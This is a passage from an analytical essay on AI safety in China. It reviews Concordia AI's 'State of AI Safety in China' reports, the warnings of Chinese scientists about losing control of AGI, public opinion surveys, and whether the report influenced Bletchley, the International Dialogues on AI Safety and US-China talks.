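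Since companies may run tests that they never publish, some outsiders test the released models themselves. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT published the full results of its security tests of coding models for the first time in November 2025. Concordia AI now runs a public monitor that compares the capability and safety scores of 47 frontier models from several countries. Labenz infers from this monitor, and from separate work on how easily users can get round safeguards, that OpenAI and Anthropic have the best-protected models. He thinks most of the gap between the US and China would disappear if those two companies were excluded.

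The larger companies appear to have become less passive. Concordia AI reported in autumn 2026 on a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of the model GLM-5.3. Thorbecke (2026), in the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary issue. However, the 2023 judgement on publication before launch still holds.

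### Scientists' warnings

A few leading Chinese experts expressed worries about advanced AI as early as 2016, and more academics took up the subject after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists who advised the government on AI strategy, wrote an article with colleagues about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can. They drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for possible ways to control such a system.

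The discussion became much more open in 2023. Some Chinese professionals signed the Future of Life Institute's March open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its Chinese signatories included Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who had become a dean at Tsinghua. Two big technology conferences in Beijing, the Zhongguancun Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI's conference, held detailed debates on frontier AI risks that year.

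Concordia AI concluded that AI safety had become a more mainstream subject. Open letters and conference programmes are good evidence that prominent people were willing to speak about it, but not of what most Chinese researchers thought. Concordia AI had also co-hosted the safety forum at the Beijing Academy's conference, so it had helped create part of the trend it described.

Several experts used the phrase "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), common in Chinese official language, which means working out the worst that could happen and preparing for it before pursuing the best result. By this reasoning, even a small chance that people permanently lose control of AI deserves serious preparation. Concordia AI compared this with the European Union's precautionary principle, under which governments may act against a serious danger before scientists have proved it. The phrase is useful for raising extreme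 risks in a political setting because officials already know it. But it does not specify how likely a disaster must be to justify action, how much progress to give up to prevent it, or whether to prepare by pausing development or by racing to build better defences.

"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", a paper published in the same week as the 2023 report, made more specific proposals. It was written by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and by Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, among others. The paper warned of misuse and of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems, and asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Concordia AI saw agreement between Chinese and Western scientists, on both the risks and what to do about them, in the paper and in the first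 of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held that month.

Experts agreed less closely on how much staff or funding should go to safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, the investor Kai-Fu Lee and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, discussed minimum shares between 10% and 20%, and even those would have been ambitious. By 2024, they had mostly won support for the idea of a minimum among a small circle of influential people, rather than a rule that companies had to follow.

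Bill Drexel, an American policy analyst, has cautioned that such statements may have official clearance or may serve to buy time. The first possibility is easy to accept. In late 2023 Gao Wen wrote two articles for newspapers under the Central Party School and the party's publicity department, and one of their themes was that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity". Nobody publishes such a claim there against the party's wishes. Gao could still be sincere, and the clearance is evidence that the party tolerated his warning, though much weaker evidence that the leadership shared his view.

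If the aim is to buy time, scientists would be trying to persuade foreign rivals to slow down while Chinese laboratories caught up. This could fit a joint appeal in English, but it fits what scientists have said within China less well. Huang and Gao wrote about AGI risks before ChatGPT made the race urgent, and Gao's newspaper articles addressed Chinese officials. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, raised the loss of control in a speech to members of China's top political advisory body. The same speech covered China's competitive advantages and possible routes to AGI, so one person can easily worry about the risk and also want to win.

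Later events give Drexel's suspicion better support. The scientists' proposals placed little burden on China, since no law made companies spend a fixed share on safety and the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments didn't publish their frameworks. This is a reason to doubt the scientists' influence, but it is weaker evidence about their motives, because sincere experts often fail to persuade governments and companies. Zeng Yi has continued to argue for safety. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with a commentator from People's Daily, he explained why safety should come before speed in the pursuit of superintelligence.

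### Public opinion

Concordia AI said it had little evidence about public opinion, because the existing surveys were old, had few participants and often asked imprecise questions. It tentatively concluded that the Chinese public thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms, and that people saw an existential risk from AGI but still wanted to develop it.

The second conclusion came from one survey, almost certainly the one that Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, published two years after carrying it out. They put 13 questions online between May and July 2021, partly by sharing the link with contacts on the messaging app WeChat, and received 1,032 valid responses. "Strong AI" in their questions meant both AGI and superintelligence, which surpasses people in every respect. Three of the questions matter most here:

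- Can strong AI be achieved? More than three-quarters of the AI researchers and developers said yes, with similar results in other groups.
- Does strong AI pose existential risks to humans? 68% said yes.
- Should strong AI be developed? 77% said yes.

If everyone answered the last two questions, at least 45% of respondents said yes to both. Concordia AI took this to suggest that people thought the risks were controllable. That is possible, and about 69% said that strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans. But when Zeng and Sun asked people to describe the risks in their own words, the most common worry was that strong AI would be uncontrollable. Respondents may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, or the danger too distant to matter, since most did not expect strong AI before 2050. A yes-or-no question about existential risk also doesn't distinguish someone who fears a 1%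 chance of disaster from someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain.

The respondents also poorly represent the general public. About 29% were AI scholars or developers, and another 27% worked in other natural sciences. The survey is more informative about educated people with an interest in AI, although it did not sample them randomly.

In the days after the pause letter, Zeng's institutes ran a second survey, described in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). Of its 566 participants, 33% supported a six-month pause of some kind, 31% opposed one and 30% thought it wouldn't work. But 91% wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in services to society, and even among people who worked on large models, 81% did. The question listed no drawbacks or specific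 rules, which made it easy to agree. As 92% of participants had already heard of large AI models, they too were probably better informed than most people in China.

In a larger international poll, Ipsos asked 24,471 adults in 34 countries whether a rogue AI program was likely to cause serious trouble around the world in 2023. On average, 27% said it was likely, and the share was much higher in some countries, including China (World Economic Forum, 2023). The question was ambiguous, because a "rogue AI program" could mean anything from a badly behaved chatbot to a system that has escaped human control.

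Later polls have not resolved this. In March 2024 The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, found that 63% of respondents thought continued AI development might lead to a loss of control, but it didn't define "loss of control", and over two-thirds of its sample were under 35. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* describes a 2024 survey in which students at elite universities were largely optimistic about AI and ranked it lowest among possible existential threats. This need not contradict Zeng and Sun's result, because a student can believe that AI might end humanity and still worry more about nuclear war.

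## How the report was received and used in international dialogue

Most of the evidence about who read the 2023 report comes from its publisher. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, the 2024 edition, Zhou, Ng and Tse listed what had happened to the first edition in less than seven months:

| Reported use | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| Tse shared the report with other attendees at Bletchley | Concordia AI |
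| The team briefed more than a dozen organisations on it | Concordia AI |
| Politico covered it | Concordia AI, which does not describe the coverage |
| Sixth Tone covered it | Sixth Tone's own article |
| Jeffrey Ding recommended it | Ding's newsletter, ChinAI |

Concordia AI named five of the organisations it briefed: the Brookings Institution and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, both think tanks in Washington; Google DeepMind; the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers; and the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change. These groups could use the information because they advise governments, build frontier models or represent companies that do. Concordia AI did not give dates for the briefings or record how anyone reacted. None of the five is a government department, although the full list may include some.

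### What Western readers took from it

Ding recommended the report as a "must-read" in ChinAI's *The Long Road to Speech AI (part 2)* on 30 October 2023, a week after the report came out and two days before the summit. He praised its effort to map the whole field and quoted two of its findings, on domestic governance and technical research, including Concordia AI's caveats about unused regulatory tools and neglected dangerous capabilities. The recommendation is good evidence that a specialist found the report useful, but Ding did not assess its findings. The forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China* likewise consists mostly of the executive summary, after a remark that the report looks informative.

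Later discussion of the report's message left out some of its caveats. On 9 May 2024, the Carnegie Council published an interview with Tse and Ng, also called *The State of AI Safety in China*. The interview's introduction describes AI safety and governance as "much more advanced in China than is generally appreciated" and concludes that international coordination is "therefore quite possible". Ng made a similar argument in the interview.

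Chinese work on AI safety makes coordination easier. Governments that worry about terrorists misusing AI have something to discuss, and officials who test chatbots have some of the experience needed to run a joint testing programme. But each side must also believe that the other will keep an agreement, and Western governments must want China to take part. Wendell Wallach, who interviewed Tse, expected critics to point to failed talks on autonomous weapons. Tse had already pointed to more hopeful signs, including a March 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which the United States proposed and China co-sponsored along with more than 120 other countries. Such resolutions show that governments can agree on wording, but they are weaker evidence that governments would accept limits on their own developers.

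Ng also argued that if other countries leave China out, it may build separate institutions with its own partners, which would make coordination harder later. Ng mentioned an AI study group that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa had announced. This argument for inviting China applies even if its safety work is poor.

Wallach, who had known Tse for years, read the report sympathetically and thought the United States had nothing close to China's AI legislation. Neither he nor Ding tested the report against the doubts Bill Drexel and Alex Colville have raised about Chinese scientists' statements and Chinese content rules.

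### Sixth Tone's article

In January 2024, Sixth Tone cited the report as evidence that Chinese interest in AI safety had clearly risen over the previous year. Its first example was local policies in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu that promoted AGI and large models. Some of these policies also called for research into aligning AGI with human intentions.

The 2023 report cannot be Sixth Tone's source for all four policies, because two of them appeared after it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5* dates Shanghai's policy to 7 November 2023 and Guangdong's to the following week. Sixth Tone may have learned of these two from the newsletter or from Ng, whom it quotes. A footnote in the newsletter cites pages 19 to 21 of the report for the similar policies in Beijing and Chengdu. The point Sixth Tone explicitly credits to the report is that Beijing's measures might foreshadow national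 policy. This fits the dates, because Beijing issued its policy in May 2023.

Sixth Tone also reported Concordia AI's criticism that the Chinese state had yet to make a major investment in safety research. The article included an interview with Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who was trying to make the decisions of advanced models easier to understand. Fu estimated that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety research, partly because he could not get enough funding, especially from industry. He also worried that the work might not help his career. This is only one researcher's account, but it suggests reasons why a scientist who cares about safety might publish little on it, and a survey of papers and policies would easily miss them.

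### Readers in China

Evidence of a Chinese response to the report, official or otherwise, is scarce. Tse told the Carnegie Council that many colleagues and collaborators in China had appreciated it, but these were friendly readers, and Concordia AI had consulted some Chinese experts while preparing the report. The 2024 edition's examples of how the report was used include no Chinese ministry, laboratory or Chinese-language newspaper.

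For readers in China, Concordia AI released a Chinese-language report on the risks, safety and governance of frontier large models. It did so at an event of the Boao Forum for Asia, a China-based organisation that brings together political and business leaders, where Tse moderated a session on AI-generated content on 29 October 2023. The title of the Chinese report, which was not a translation of *State of AI Safety in China*, suggests that it dealt with the models and their risks, whereas the English report described what people in China were doing about them.

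Concordia AI could also take part more directly in Chinese debates, and so influence experts who had not read its English report. The day after the Boao event, a team of senior Chinese researchers released a survey of alignment research. Its co-authors included Tse, Ng and their colleague Yawen Duan, as well as Gao Wen and Zhu Songchun, the two scientists who later raised AGI risks before party and political audiences.

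At least one Chinese website, the research report collection Faxian Baogao (发现报告), carries the 2024 edition of Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China*. The report appears there under a Chinese title describing it as a panoramic report on AI safety in China, though the text is in English. Its presence on the site makes it easier to find but does not show whether officials or researchers read it.

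### Checking the claim of influence against the dates

Several diplomatic events took place close to the report's publication, which makes it tempting to credit the report with some of them.

"State of AI Safety in China" appeared only nine days before the Bletchley summit, too late to influence China's invitation. In October the Financial Times was already citing two Chinese officials who said their government would send at least one representative, according to the same issue of ChinAI that recommended the report. Concordia AI's public campaign for the invitation in the summer of 2023 could have helped, particularly as the Carnegie Endowment later called the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct".

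The first International Dialogue on AI Safety also took place in October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened it and must have begun arranging it well before 23 October. The participants wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability and to require outside audits. They also proposed "red lines", or limits on AI behaviour, and wanted operators to shut down any system that crossed one.

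Participants in the second dialogue, held in Beijing in March 2024, agreed on five red lines: an AI system should not copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. The signatories included Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI. Participants could have read the report by then, but the scientists were probably continuing their own work, since the first dialogue had already called for red lines and Premier Li Qiang had discussed them at Davos in January.

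The report had slightly more opportunity to influence the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed. The UK Government (2023) dates the agreement to 1 November, the first day of the summit. A delegate could have read the report in the preceding nine days, but the copies Tse shared at the summit probably came too late to affect the text. Tse had argued beforehand that a shared statement should be a top priority, but summit hosts usually want one anyway, so the declaration is weak evidence that anyone followed this advice.

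The report may have helped delegates understand China's position at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session about human control of AI and a greater voice for developing countries. He referred to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the report explained in English. A delegate who had read it would have known that these were established Chinese positions rather than concessions made for the summit.

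Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden met in San Francisco on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The American summary of the meeting mentioned the risks of advanced AI systems, a subject close to the report's. There is no evidence that either government used the report. Some influence is possible, because the report had come out three weeks earlier and the think tanks that Concordia AI briefed could have passed on what they learned, but the dates of those briefings are not public. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), a Time article published after the Bletchley summit, had still treated China's cooperation with the United States as an open question.

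The first round of US-China talks on AI was scheduled for Geneva on 14 May 2024, the day Concordia AI published the report's second edition. The two governments also launched an AI dialogue in May 2026, under President Donald Trump, and Concordia AI was still writing about what would follow that October. By then there had been so many other meetings and reports that it would be impossible to isolate any effect of the 2023 report.

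A Carnegie Endowment study offers another explanation for China's growing involvement. It traces the country's AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, to years of effort by well-connected Chinese experts. Concern began among a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Senior figures later took part in international forums, including the Bletchley summit, and contributed to international publications. In this account, influence depends mainly on people with access to both foreign scientists and Chinese officials. Many of these people had begun their work long before the 2023 report introduced them to English readers.

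The report had limited success if it was meant to end the belief that China does not care about AI safety, since Tse still argued against that belief in the later opinion piece for Time.

### Later editions

Zhou, Ng and Tse said in May 2024 that they were updating the report because of positive feedback and rapid developments in AI. The 2024 edition has 107 slides, most of them about what had changed since October 2023. Ng used it as the basis for the talk *AI Policy in China*. Concordia AI also published a review of 2024 that covered all six of the original report's subjects except public opinion.

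A 2025 edition followed the 2023 and 2024 versions, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Tse. Concordia AI released the 2026 edition in July 2026, along with an interactive website. The series has given foreign readers a regular way to follow the field, though any effect of the first edition on a particular negotiation is harder to demonstrate.

### The dialogue database

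For the 2024 edition, Concordia AI built a database of unofficial talks on AI between China and Western countries. It covers Track 1.5 dialogues, which bring officials together with outside experts, and Track 2 dialogues, which involve only people outside government. Concordia AI counted eight since 2022, two of which focused on frontier AI safety and governance. For comparison, there were at least 40 dialogues on all subjects between China and the United States alone.

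Most participants in the dialogues were foreign policy and military experts. Scientists, company representatives and specialists in biosecurity or cybersecurity were less common. This is a practical problem because diplomats can agree that AI should not help anyone make a biological weapon, but they need biologists and AI developers to decide how to test whether it can. The count of dialogues is small, but it cannot include meetings that the organisers kept secret, and it does not measure results such as the detailed joint statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

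In the Carnegie Council interview, Ng described how such talks could lead to practical cooperation. Countries would first agree on red lines and then form a network of partners to test models. The partners could share information about new risks, develop common standards and use the test results to help decide whether to build more powerful systems. Ng cited the British and American AI safety institutes, which had agreed to test a publicly accessible model together, as an example.

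Testing would probably be harder to agree on than red lines. Ding told Sixth Tone that people in industry might worry that discussing safety would reveal something about their company's AI capabilities. For example, a test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack also measures the model's hacking ability. Partners could reduce this risk by sharing their methods and keeping detailed results private, but each side would then have to trust the other's conclusions.

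### Concordia AI as a participant

Concordia AI's staff have also joined the international work that the firm describes. Countries at Bletchley agreed to support a Bengio-led scientific report on AI, and Ng had joined its writing team by May 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists Ng as a contributor. Ng brings detailed knowledge of Chinese research to this major international assessment. The 2023 report may have led to Ng's appointment, but Ng's wider work could also explain it.

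Concordia AI helps organise some of the dialogue it reports on. By July 2026, it was hosting its own forum on frontier AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its published takeaways from the forum feature Bengio, Xue Lan and the UN official Amandeep Singh Gill.
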